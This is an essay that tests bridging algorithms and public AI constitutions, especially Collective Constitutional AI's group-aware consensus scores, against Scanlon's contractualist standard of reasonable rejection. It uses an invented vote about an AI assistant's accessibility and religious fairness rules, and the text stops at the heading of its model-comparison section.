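# Bridging algorithms and generative social choice as tests of reasonable rejection

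## The question, and an example to test it on

If people who usually disagree all accept a rule, does that show that no one could reasonably reject it? The question connects contractualism, a theory in moral philosophy, with a family of voting systems designed to find agreement between opposed groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 formula, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. A principle here is a general rule about which reasons suffice for acting in a given kind of situation. Rejecting a principle is reasonable if the objection to it still stands after being compared with other people's objections to the alternatives.

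The voting systems measure something easier to observe, which is whether people on opposite sides say yes to the same short text. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of online dialogues that more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders held during the war, between April and July 2024. The dialogues produced ten joint statements, five to world leaders and five to residents of the region. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with every statement. The lowest agreement on any side was 92% for "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" and 84% for a call to end occupation and settlement expansion.

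These are high numbers for such a conflict, but the participants were volunteers who already worked for peace, and Konya and colleagues do not present them as typical of either population. They also warn that people on different sides agree more easily on abstract or bland statements than on concrete ones. Up to 16% of the people on one side did not agree with the statement on occupation. Even in a perfect sample, that percentage could not settle the philosophical question of whether any of them had an objection to which the others ought to yield.

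The same idea now appears in several forms. Bridging ranks items by the approval they get from people who usually disagree. The assumption, as described in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026), is that attention to such items can reduce unproductive conflict and promote cooperation. In a simple illustration from *Bridging Systems* (2023), a social-media feed puts the post that both parties like first and the most divisive post last. Community Notes, the feature on X that adds user-written context to other users' posts, uses bridging.

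A developer can also use the winning statements to train an AI model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers train a language model to follow a written list of rules, called its constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) drew such a list from the votes of 1,002 US adults and trained a model on it.

Generative social choice goes further by having a language model write the statements. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally assumes that the options are fixed before anyone votes. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) introduced a version in which the model writes new options and predicts how each participant would rate them. Their trial produced five statements on abortion policy that were meant to represent a population together, so no single statement had to please everyone.

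To explain why acceptance matters so much in this work, Huang and colleagues cite Iason Gabriel, who argues that aligning AI with human values means finding principles that people widely hold to be fair, and that this doesn't require first identifying the true moral theory. On that view, a vote across divided groups is good evidence of success. On Scanlon's view, the strength of that evidence depends on what the votes contain and how the system counts them.

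### The vote table

Bridging systems and public constitutions both start from a table of votes. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the table used in Polis, an open-source web application. Taiwan's vTaiwan platform used Polis to deliberate on the regulation of Uber, and Huang and colleagues adapted it for their constitution. Participants write their own short statements and vote on one another's, one at a time. Each row of the table is a participant and each column is a statement. A cell holds +1 if the participant agreed with the statement, −1 if they disagreed and 0 if they passed.

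*Polis Opinion Matrix*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, notes that most cells stay empty. In the study by Huang and colleagues, 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. Even if all the votes were on those 275 statements, they filled only about 14% of the table.

Polis fills in a missing vote with the average of the votes that other people cast on the same statement. Suppose that 80 of 100 participants see a statement, 76 agree and 4 disagree. The average is (76 − 4)/80 = 0.9, so Polis assigns a value of 0.9 to each of the 20 people who never saw the statement. It uses these values only to help place people on a map of opinion. When Polis estimates how much of a group agrees with a statement, it uses the votes that members of the group cast.

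Remesh, the platform Konya and colleagues used, instead fills the gaps with a statistical model that predicts how each participant would have voted on the statements they did not see. It then ranks statements using both the actual and the predicted votes. For this reason, Konya and colleagues asked participants in a final round to vote on every finished statement, and used no predictions. The figures of 84% and above come from that round.

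The gaps are also not random. Polis sends statements to participants in an order that is partly random and partly weighted. A statement gets more weight if many people have agreed with it and few have passed, if votes on it help to tell participants apart, and if it is new. The bonus for newness starts at a factor of nine for a statement without votes and falls towards one as votes come in. A statement that people disagree with early on therefore tends to reach fewer participants.

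Somebody also has to decide which columns exist. Huang and colleagues began with 21 statements of their own, to show participants what a usable rule looked like, and required each participant to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that a constitution could not bring about, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", and rewrote some statements so that they could keep them. Nobody can vote for a proposal that was never submitted or that the researchers removed, because it has no column.

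The table doesn't record people's reasons, so someone who disagrees with a rule because it would shut her out of a public service gets the same −1 as someone who disagrees because she dislikes the wording.

### Opinion groups

An opinion group is a set of participants whom an algorithm puts together because they vote alike. To find these groups, Polis first turns the table of votes into a two-dimensional map. Each participant starts as a point in a space with 275 dimensions, one for each statement. Polis uses a standard technique, principal components analysis, to find the two directions along which the votes vary most, and plots everyone on those two.

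People who voted on little end up near the middle of the map, because most of their row consists of averages. Polis corrects for this by moving each person outward by a factor of

$$\sqrt{C/C_p}$$

where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ the number on which person $p$ voted. Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 moves to twice the original distance from the centre. Participants with fewer than seven votes drop out of the analysis, a threshold that Small and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

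Next the software divides the map into clusters using k-means. It places $k$ centres on the map, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. To save computation, Polis first gathers the participants into 100 small clusters and then groups those. Polis tries every $k$ from 2 to 5 and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how similar people are to their own cluster with how different they are from the others. A new $k$ must come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, because otherwise the number of groups would keep changing as votes came in.

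This procedure puts everyone in the analysis into exactly one of at most five groups. It groups people whose overall voting patterns are similar, without processing the language of the statements. A need or circumstance that people share affects the grouping only as far as it shows in those patterns, and if it is relevant to just one statement out of 275, it will hardly show at all.

There are other ways to define the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* page acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect groups and that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns. Its glossary entry *Opinion Group* adds that one could define a group without an algorithm, by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements.

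Konya and colleagues based the sides on the conflict and counted three: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Dividing people only into Israelis and Palestinians would have risked marginalising the third group, who may not fully identify with either. The decision affected the results because the published figure for each statement is the lowest level of agreement on any side, so adding a side can lower that figure but never raise it.

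Community Notes places people on a continuous scale of viewpoints rather than in groups, and looks for notes that people across that scale find helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the system under its earlier name. "People who usually disagree" therefore means different things in different systems, and a statement that bridges the divide under one definition may fail to do so under another.

### A constructed example

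The following example uses a hypothetical vote, with numbers invented to make the differences between the systems easy to see.

A public body has to choose rules for an AI assistant that residents will use to deal with it. It invites 100 voters, who vote on a long list of statements in the manner of Polis. From the votes on the whole list the algorithm finds two opinion groups, A and B, of 50 people each. Four of the voters are deaf. On most of the list they vote much as other people do, and the algorithm places two of them in A and two in B. Four statements from the list matter here:

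| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B |
|---|---|---|
| S1: "answer by voice only" | 96% | 96% |
| S2: "give equal help to users of every religion" | 98% | 40% |
| S3: "be fair" | 95% | 95% |
| S4: "answer in text, with voice on request" | 90% | 86% |

All 100 people voted on S1, S2 and S4. In each group, 48 people agree with S1, and the two who disagree are the deaf voters. Forty-nine people in A and 20 in B agree with S2, while 45 in A and 43 in B agree with S4. Ten people in each group never saw S3. Of the 40 in each group who did, 38 agree with it, which gives the 95%.

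S1 and S4 are rival answers to the question of how the assistant should reply, and the body can adopt only one. But voters judge each statement separately and can agree with both. The totals show that at least 43 people in A and 41 in B did so. Real public votes also allow this. Huang and colleagues admitted each rule to their constitution independently of the others and left the model to resolve any conflicts.

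Some of these statements are similar to ones in that study. One participant's statement read "The AI should be fair", and the researchers merged it into a rule about fairness and impartiality. Three others asked for an assistant that is accessible to, or understanding of, people with disabilities, a more general form of the concern behind S4. The public constitution also includes a rule about accepting all types of people, including people of different religions. That rule did well enough in both of the study's opinion groups to be included, so the 40% for S2 in group B is invented for the example.

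S1 and S2 are the cases to watch.

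## What makes a rejection reasonable

Whether a deaf resident could reasonably reject S1 depends on every part of Scanlon's formula. His principles are "for the general regulation of behaviour" and must serve as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement (*What We Owe to Each Other*, 1998, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### The parts of the formula

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon uses promising to show what a principle looks like. If you have assured someone that you will do something, and you have good reason to think they want the assurance and may rely on it, you normally have a conclusive reason to do it. The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions, such as breaking a promise because a third person badly needs help. Scanlon doubts that anyone can state in advance how serious the need must be. Many principles are therefore only outlines,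 and people have to use judgement to apply them.

"Answer by voice only" is not yet a principle, because it contains no reasons. The closest principle would be that the convenience of a purely spoken service is reason enough for a public body to give residents no other way to get an answer.

Because principles regulate behaviour in general, an objection to one can rest on everything that would follow if people commonly accepted it. Helping a stranger once may be a small burden, but a principle that required help at every opportunity could take over a person's life. People also have reason to want assurance. For example, they have reason to want both privacy and confidence that nobody will intrude. A deaf resident can therefore object to more than the inconvenience of a single answer she could not hear, because under S1 she could never rely on the service.

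The people in Scanlon's imagined agreement are informed and know their own circumstances, so a deaf person considers S1 knowing that they are deaf. The political philosopher John Rawls instead had people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be.

Their agreement is also unforced, so it doesn't count if someone says yes only because the consequences of refusing would be too bad for her. Each of them wants to find principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject, a condition that *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (Everson, 2007) quotes from the book. In theories that go back to Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, people bargain for their own advantage.

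Finally, the agreement is general in that it covers people in every position. As the philosopher Derek Parfit points out in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Scanlon includes people who do not exist yet. Scanlon leaves out animals because only beings who can assess reasons can accept or reject a principle, but he thinks animals' suffering gives us moral reasons of another kind.

The hardest word in Scanlon's formula is "reasonably", by which he means that a person has sufficient reason to do something, given a specified range of considerations. If it meant "morally right", the formula would be circular, because it is supposed to explain wrongness. Someone who refuses to believe what the evidence clearly supports, for example, is unreasonable, but calling her unreasonable is not a moral criticism. When someone objects to a principle, the relevant considerations are how it would affect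 her life and how it and the alternatives would affect everyone else.

This doesn't remove the need for value judgements. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the book in 1999, thought that people would have to make them at every step. He thought the method identifies the questions to ask but doesn't provide a procedure for answering them.

Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, raises a harder problem. A utilitarian, who judges principles by the total happiness they produce, could call it unreasonable to reject a principle that burdens you if others gain more than you lose. Scanlon answers this in an early essay, but Darwall finds the answer unsatisfying. He argues instead that people have equal standing to demand justifications from one another, and that this standing excludes the utilitarian's claim.

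### Comparing the objections

To test a principle, we imagine the lives people would lead if everyone adopted it, and look for the person with the strongest objection. We then do the same for each alternative. According to Jussi Suikkanen's chapter *Contractualism*, the person with the strongest objection to the original principle can reasonably reject it if there is an alternative to which no one has an equally serious objection. If every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else, she has to withdraw her objection.

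A little notation makes the structure easier to see. Write $b_i(P)$ for the strength of person $i$'s objection to principle $P$, and

$$m(P) = \max_i b_i(P)$$

for the strongest objection that any one person has to it. Someone can reasonably reject $P$ if there is an alternative $Q$ with $m(Q) < m(P)$. Suppose that the strongest objection to a principle has strength 3, and that the only two alternatives have strongest objections of 5 and 8. The person with the objection of 3 has to give way. If somebody then thinks of a new alternative whose strongest objection is 2, she no longer has to. The verdict on a principle can therefore change when a new option appears, even if nothing about the principle itself has changed.

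Using numbers for the strength of reasons is only a convenience. Scanlon doesn't think we have any clear idea of how strong a reason is apart from our judgements about whether it would be sufficient when it conflicts with other reasons. Five hours of pain give a person a stronger reason to object than five minutes of the same pain, but inferring the strength of the reason from the length of the pain is still a value judgement. Scanlon is also inclined to agree with Parfit that the same relief can matter more for a person who is worse off.

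In Scanlon's example, which Nagel quotes at length, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes, and the match will last another hour. Jones's objection to waiting is stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing 15 minutes of football, so the station should free him now. Nagel adds a variation in which the only way to rescue Jones immediately would kill Smith, who is also pinned under the equipment. Jones could not then reasonably object if the station freed Smith first.

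The objections have to rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which people have because of their position and not their particular tastes. Suikkanen's examples include physical harm, poverty, ill health, being unable to trust others, and having little access to education. Being unable to hear gives someone a generic reason to object to S1, while finding the assistant's voice irritating does not. So the objection to S1 exists even if none of the 100 voters is deaf, as long as deaf people have to use the service.

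Generic reasons aren't limited to welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive if at least 90% of people keep off it. A principle could reserve the right to walk on the grass for members of a privileged racial minority. Other people could reject this principle in favor of one under which nobody walks on the grass, even though they would gain nothing from the change. They object that the principle treats race as a ground for giving out benefits, and so fails to respect them.

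### Applying the comparison to S1, S2 and S4

S1 fails because a deaf resident could reasonably reject it, even though 96% of each group agreed with it. She has the strongest objection, since S1 would shut her out of a service she needs to deal with a public body. Under S4, residents who want speech would at most have to ask for it. A blind resident might have to ask every time, which is a real nuisance but a much smaller burden than exclusion.

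No one has sufficient reason to reject S4 in favour of S1. Twelve of the 100 voters did not agree with S4, and some of them may have had good reasons, but none of them would lose access to the service as long as it is easy to ask for speech. A complete verdict would also have to consider other alternatives. If the assistant could ask each resident once which form she prefers and remember the answer, a blind resident might have sufficient reason to reject S4 in favour of that rule.

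The obvious alternative to S2 is a rule that lets the assistant give some users less help because of their religion. Those users would get worse service, and the rule would also treat their religion as a reason to give them less, much like race in the lawn example. Thirty of the 50 people in group B did not agree with S2. If they think people of another faith don't deserve equal help, that is an opinion about others, not a burden S2 puts on their own lives.

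Someone in B might have a better objection if she took "equal help" to mean identical help and worried that an assistant that ignored religious holidays would serve her community badly. This would be a good reason to word the principle more carefully, but it would not justify unequal help. Unless someone in B has a weightier objection than these, no one could reasonably reject S2.

### Whether objections add up

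In 1998 Scanlon did not allow people to add their objections together. Jones's claim is just as strong whether the World Cup match has one million viewers or a hundred million, because each viewer may object only on her own behalf and no single person suffers the combined loss. This restriction protects people whom a large majority could otherwise outweigh. It also fits the aim of justifying a principle to each person, since a large total gain is not a gain to the person who bears the burden.

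Parfit thought this was the wrong way to protect them. He imagined doctors who must choose a treatment for Jack and many other people, all aged 25, who will die at 30 without treatment. One treatment would let Jack live to 70 but do nothing for the others. Another would let everyone live to 35. Jack would gain 40 years from the first treatment, while each person would gain only five from the second. If we compare objections one at a time, the doctors should treat only Jack, even if there are a million others. Parfit considered this clearly false and concluded that Scanlon should let people appeal to their group's total gain.

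Scanlon has since changed his mind about part of this, though he did not adopt Parfit's solution. In his 2025 paper he calls it a mistake to compare an objection with only the strongest reason on the other side. Suppose a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or a larger group on another before the tide rises. The lone stranger has as strong a reason to want to live as any one of the others, so a one-to-one comparison ends in a tie. On the revised view, she must consider everyone who would die if the rescuer saved her. One of their reasons balances hers, and the rest count against her rejecting a principle of saving the larger group.

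Reasons for rejecting a principle still can't be added together across people. Suppose that four people are on one rock and three are on another, and that a principle permits the rescuer to save the three instead of the four. Each of the four can object only to her own death. But her companions' lives affect how her objection is weighed, because if she gets her way, her three companions live and the three on the other rock die. The reasons of those two groups balance each other, so nothing counts against her own reason to live. Each of the four can therefore reasonably reject the principle on her own behalf.

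The revision leaves open how many smaller burdens it takes to balance a larger one, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general answer. He also thinks some reasons are irrelevant to some decisions. He still believes the station should free Jones, and doubts that anyone has to weigh strangers' momentary enjoyment against severe pain. He concedes that relevance is broadly a moral question, which makes his theory less useful as an explanation of morality.

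In the constructed vote, 96 people agreed with S1. On the 1998 view, their combined convenience could not count against rejecting it. On the 2025 view it might, but only if the convenience of hearing a reply without asking is relevant to whether someone else can use the service at all, and it seems no more relevant than the enjoyment of the match. The answer could be different if many residents were unable to read or to ask for speech. They would then stand to lose the same thing as the deaf residents, and their numbers would count against rejecting S1.

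### Burdens that depend on chance

Many rules burden people we can't identify in advance. Nagel describes Scanlon's example of construction in a city, which will sometimes severely injure a pedestrian even when the builders take care. Scanlon argues that no one could reasonably reject a rule that allows careful construction, not even someone who is later injured. A ban would restrict almost everyone's life, while careful construction poses only a small risk to each person.

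Philosophers disagree about whether to compare the prospects that people face beforehand or what happens to them in the end. Suikkanen describes a case on each side. In one, a health policy forces a few people, chosen at random, to take part in dangerous medical experiments that benefit everyone else. If each person has a 0.999 probability of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.001 probability of a harm worth −1,000, each person's expected value is 99.9 − 1 = 98.9. The policy may improve everyone's prospects, but it still seems that the victims could reasonably reject it, which supports comparing outcomes.

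The other case comes from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines, and there is time to produce only one. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 0.999 chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.001 chance of dying. If we compare outcomes, the children who would die under Vaccine 2 have the strongest objection, so Vaccine 1 is the right choice. Yet Suikkanen expects that most of us would prefer Vaccine 2 for any given child, which supports comparing prospects instead.

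Suikkanen considers the dispute unresolved. The dispute doesn't affect S1, because the four deaf voters already know the burden would fall on them.

### Why Scanlon asks about rejection

Suikkanen gives two reasons why Scanlon did not ask which principles everyone accepts. First, people disagree so much about morality that there may be no such principles. Second, a self-sacrificing person may agree to a principle because it helps others, even though it is very bad for her. If her agreement settled the matter, it would be right to treat her badly, even though her generosity does not weaken the objection she could have made.

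If one of the two deaf voters in group A had agreed with S1 because she didn't want to be a nuisance, agreement in that group would have risen from 96% to 98%, but her reason for rejecting the rule would have been just as strong.

In 2025 Scanlon wrote that he somewhat regretted the name "contractualism", which suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. Even a perfect simulation of what people would agree to would therefore not show which principles can reasonably be rejected, unless the simulated people agreed or refused for reasons that were in fact sufficient.

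### Gaus's alternative

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus also believed that rules must be justifiable to everyone, but he let people judge them by their own standards. His test uses "Members of the Public". *The Order of Public Reason*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes them as mildly idealised versions of real people. They deliberate well and judge only on the relevant values and concerns of the people they represent, if these are intelligible to others. In Scanlon's summary of the view, a rule passes if every citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule on the matter.

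Gaus's reason for this is that people disagree deeply about values, often without anyone being unreasonable. If a rule has authority over people who have no reason of their own to endorse it, they are simply obeying others. *Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus* presents his work as an attempt to show how people can maintain moral relations despite powerful institutions and deep disagreement. They can when society's rules are justifiable to each of them. In *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, Gaus (2013) accepts that this requirement makes the truth about social morality depend on what some group of people can endorse.

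The test is also less strict than it may sound. A citizen only has to think that a rule is better than no rule, not that it is the best one available. Nobody has to decide how much weight to give another person's needs, the judgement that causes Scanlon the most trouble.

Scanlon objects that Gaus's kind of justification is not interactive, meaning that it doesn't weigh each person's reasons against the reasons of people in other positions. In Gaus's version, other people's reasons matter to a citizen only if she happens to care about them, or if those people's likely behaviour affects her. A single citizen who thinks that certain people don't deserve help could therefore defeat a rule that requires others to help them. Gaus defends his test as a way of treating people with respect, but Scanlon asks whether it respects the people whose needs the citizen dismisses.

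The two views probably agree about S1. A deaf resident would have good reason to prefer no rule to a rule that excludes her, at least if the public body might then offer text. They may disagree about S2. On Gaus's view, one member of group B could defeat S2 if her values were intelligible to others and gave her sufficient reason to prefer no rule. On Scanlon's view, she would need an objection that stands up against the objections of users who would get less help without S2.

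A vote on a list of statements is closer to Gaus's test, because voters can apply whatever standards they like. But a voter who disagrees with a statement may still prefer it to having no rule, and her vote does not show that preference.

### When every option seems open to rejection

The comparison may seem to fail when someone would lose everything under every option. *Contractualism: Scanlon*, a handout for a 2022 ethics course, describes Scanlon's example of a shipwreck in which people are fighting over a life vest. It seems that someone could reasonably reject either a principle that permits taking the vest by force or one that forbids it, since the latter would require people to drown without a struggle.

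If people could reasonably reject both principles, the verdict would depend on the exact wording of the theory. *Act and Principle Contractualism* (2011), following the philosopher Shelly Kagan, points out that two similar formulas are not equivalent. Under the first, an act is wrong only if no one could reasonably reject some principle that forbids it. Taking the vest would then not be wrong, because people could reject the principle that forbids it. Under the second, an act is wrong whenever people could reasonably reject every principle that permits it, so taking the vest would be wrong. Scanlon's 1998 formula is of the first kind, while his 2025 paper uses the second, stricter wording.

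Scanlon thinks no burden is so great that the person facing it may reject a principle regardless of how much others would suffer. Without such a threshold, it is no longer obvious that people could reject both principles. He also suggests that no one could reasonably reject a principle that entitles everyone to struggle for survival, because it recognises that everyone has the same claim.

Suikkanen's version of the test also avoids the deadlock. If death is the strongest objection to both principles, neither has an alternative that faces a weaker objection, so no one can reasonably reject either, and the two principles tie.

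Ties are likely to be common in less dramatic cases, and Scanlon accepts that some questions about reasons may have no definite answer. When several practices would each prevent a serious harm, he argues that people must help establish one by taking part in the social process of choosing, but his argument doesn't determine which one. Voting is an obvious way to choose, provided that every option is a rule that no one could reasonably reject.

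### What a practical test would have to capture

A test that aimed to find out whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule would need the following:

- Every affected person. The test has to cover every position in which the rule would put someone, including the positions of people who do not vote or are not yet born. It should not matter how many people are in a position, because one person's objection can be enough to reject a rule.
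- Reasons. Participants have to be able to explain how the rule would affect their lives, and the test has to separate those effects from tastes and from opinions about what other people deserve. Unfairness and disrespect count as well as losses of welfare.
- The strength of those reasons. A lost service must weigh more than a minor inconvenience, and someone has to make that judgement openly, since no scale exists from which to read it off. If Scanlon's 2025 view is correct, the test must also determine when many people's reasons together make another person's objection insufficient.
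- Comparison with alternatives. An objection to a rule succeeds or fails only in relation to the objections that people would have to other rules, so the test needs a good list of options and must consider rival rules together.
- Information. Participants need to know what the rule would do in practice if people generally followed it, both to themselves and to people in positions unlike their own.
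- Freedom from pressure. No one should accept a rule out of fear or because she has too little power to refuse, and a person's willingness to sacrifice herself should not cancel the objection that she could have made.

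## Agreement in every opinion group, and constitutions built on it

A deaf resident could reasonably reject S1, the rule that the assistant answers by voice only. Nobody has yet given a sufficient reason to reject S2, the rule of equal help for users of every religion. The two simplest measures of bridging give the opposite result in both cases.

### Two scores for the same votes

Group-aware consensus (GAC), the measure built into Polis, multiplies the levels of agreement in the different opinion groups. For a statement $s$ and a set of groups $G$,

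$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

where $P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with $s$. The score is 0 if nobody in at least one group agrees and 1 if everybody in every group does. Huang and colleagues chose GAC because a small group that strongly dissents can pull a statement down, which gives some protection from the "tyranny of the majority".

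Max-min agreement, which Konya and colleagues used, is the level of agreement in the group that likes the statement least:

$$a_{\min}(s)=\min_{g\in G}a(s,g)$$

where $a(s,g)$ is the share of group $g$ that agrees with $s$. The four statements from the constructed vote score as follows:

| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | GAC | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: "answer by voice only" | 96% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
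| S2: "give equal help to users of every religion" | 98% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| S3: "be fair" | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| S4: "answer in text, with voice on request" | 90% | 86% | 0.77 | 0.86 |

S1 ranks highest and S2 lowest on both measures. S1 therefore ranks above its direct rival, S4, even though S1 is the one that excludes people.

Neither measure depends on group size, so a group of five counts as much as a group of 500. The measures differ in how they treat uneven support. Suppose 100% of group A and 73% of group B agree with one statement, and 85% of each group agree with another. GAC ranks the first statement higher, by 0.730 to 0.7225, because the higher agreement in A makes up for the lower agreement in B, while max-min agreement ranks the second higher, by 0.85 to 0.73.

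Max-min agreement has the same form as Scanlon's 1998 test, which compares principles by the strongest objection to each. But max-min agreement depends on how much support there is in the group with the least support, while Scanlon's test depends on the weightiest reason any one person has to object.

Splitting a group also affects the two scores differently. If 90% of A and 90% of B agree with a statement, its GAC is 0.81. If the software then divides B into two groups, each with 90% agreement, GAC falls to 0.73, although nobody has changed their mind. Max-min agreement stays at 0.90. GAC is a product of the groups' agreement shares, and since no share is larger than 1, another factor can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

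### Who counts as a group

Now suppose the public body makes its four deaf voters a third group. A and B then have 48 members each, all of whom agree with S1, but nobody in the third group does. The GAC of S1 is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and its max-min agreement is also 0. If all four deaf voters agree with S4, the GAC of S4 is 43/48 × 41/48 × 1, which still rounds to 0.77. S4 now beats S1 under both measures, although no votes have changed.

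A score of exactly zero is a strong conclusion to draw from four votes. According to the formula in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), when Polis chooses which statements to show people, it corrects for small samples by adding one agreement and two votes to the count, so zero out of four becomes one out of six. With this correction in all three groups, S1 scores 0.16 and S4 scores 0.62, so S4 still wins easily.

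Polis would almost certainly not form this third group by itself, because it clusters people by their votes on the whole list, and the deaf voters agree with their neighbours on almost all of it.

Polis also tends to form few groups. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, 85 had two, 20 had three, six had four and three had five. When there are only two groups, the division will usually follow the largest disagreement in the conversation.

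Even the number of groups depends on more than the final votes. Polis updates its map as votes come in, and each update starts from the result of the one before. For 112 conversations, Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The number of groups stayed the same in 70 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new groupings are more correct. But a changed number of groups is a problem for anyone who compares GAC scores with a fixed threshold, because 90% agreement in every group gives a score of 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four.

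### A public constitution for a language model

Collective Constitutional AI was the first large test of GAC as a way to choose rules for an AI model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, ran the vote in 2023 and published the study in 2024. Polis's method sorted the 1,002 participants into two opinion groups.

The sample matched US adults by age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company could not supply data on race. Huang and colleagues also kept only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected the filter to introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many of the other 42% may also have to deal with such a model eventually.

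To decide how much agreement was enough, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic already used, which they called the Standard constitution. They split the public statements into ideas the same way and took the statements with the highest GAC until they had 95 ideas. This put the effective cut-off at a GAC of 0.723.

Huang and colleagues did this for practical reasons. They had not modified their training method and thought it was more likely to work on a document of similar length and density. A similar document also made the resulting models easier to compare. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold, so 0.723 does not measure how much agreement makes a rule justifiable. If Anthropic's own constitution had contained half as many ideas, a statement would have needed stronger public agreement to be included.

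Many statements also scored close to the cut-off. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70, so slightly fewer than half of the statements passed. The 38,252 votes average at most about 139 for each of the 275 statements, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. With 70 votes and 85% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points in each group and about 0.10 for the GAC. Chance therefore probably determined whether many of the statements passed.

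Unpopular statements probably received fewer votes than that, because Polis gave them less weight when choosing what to show next. Under the formula Gelauff gives for 2018 to early 2025, a statement with ten agreements had 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar statement with ten disagreements.

### What the cut-off lets through

With two groups, a statement reaches 0.723 if about 85% of each group agrees, or if everyone in one group and about 72% of the other agree. With more groups, it needs more support in each:

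| Number of groups | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 | GAC with 85% agreement in every group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.44 |

With more opinion groups, the researchers would still have gone down the list until they had 95 ideas, so the public constitution would have been no shorter. The cut-off would have moved, and some statements would have changed places on the list.

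By the same arithmetic, a statement can pass the cut-off even if a minority of just under 15% of participants all disagree with it, provided that they are spread evenly over both groups and everyone else agrees. In a sample of 1,002, about 150 people could all have disagreed with the same rule without keeping it out. S1's GAC of 0.92 would have been close to the highest in the study.

Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index for each statement:

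$$PI = 1-\left|\frac{n_{\text{agree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}-\frac{n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right|$$

The polarisation index is 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25, and they argue that such low polarisation reduces the risk that subgroups will feel unrepresented and reject the rules. This is plausible for large subgroups, but every deaf voter rejects S1, whose index is 1 − (0.96 − 0.04) = 0.08, far below the median.

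Treating small minorities as separate groups would not solve this, because there would be too few votes from each. Participants cast at most about 14% of the possible votes, so a minority of 40 people would have cast five or six votes on a typical statement. To find out what such a group thinks of a rule, the organisers would have to ask all of its members about it.

This doesn't show that the actual public constitution contains a rule like S1. One of its principles is to choose the response that is most "accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The Standard constitution has no specific principle on this subject. Many people without disabilities must have voted for the accessibility principle. A minority can do well in such a vote if others support its interests, but the scoring doesn't require anyone to do so.

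### The statements that were left out

The study's appendix gives examples of statements that failed. Four had low overall agreement: "AI should not give advice", "AI should be an ordained minister", "AI should have emotion", and a demand not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two others failed because they lacked consensus across the opinion groups. Under one, the AI would put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and under the other, it would put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare.

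It is hard to tell whose objections kept these statements out of the constitution. The appendix doesn't show which opinion group disagreed with which of the last two. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone, though they recognise that doing so could help check whether marginalised people were represented. They released the anonymised votes, so other researchers can work out how each opinion group voted, but not why.

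The researchers wrote both of the opposed statements, which were among the 21 examples they used to start the conversation. They marked eight of those examples as potentially controversial. One of the eight, against endorsing conspiracy theories, resembles a principle in the final constitution. The other seven, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and a statement about respect for non-Western perspectives, do not appear there, which suggests that they fell below the cut-off.

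The scores don't show whether people voted against giving priority to marginalised communities because they expected to get worse help themselves or because they thought those communities didn't deserve it.

Leaving out both sides of a disagreement also doesn't settle it. A model will still get requests where individual liberty and the common good conflict, and the public constitution gives it no rule for choosing between them. Huang and colleagues say that such trade-offs need much more human input than their study provided.

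### The model comparison

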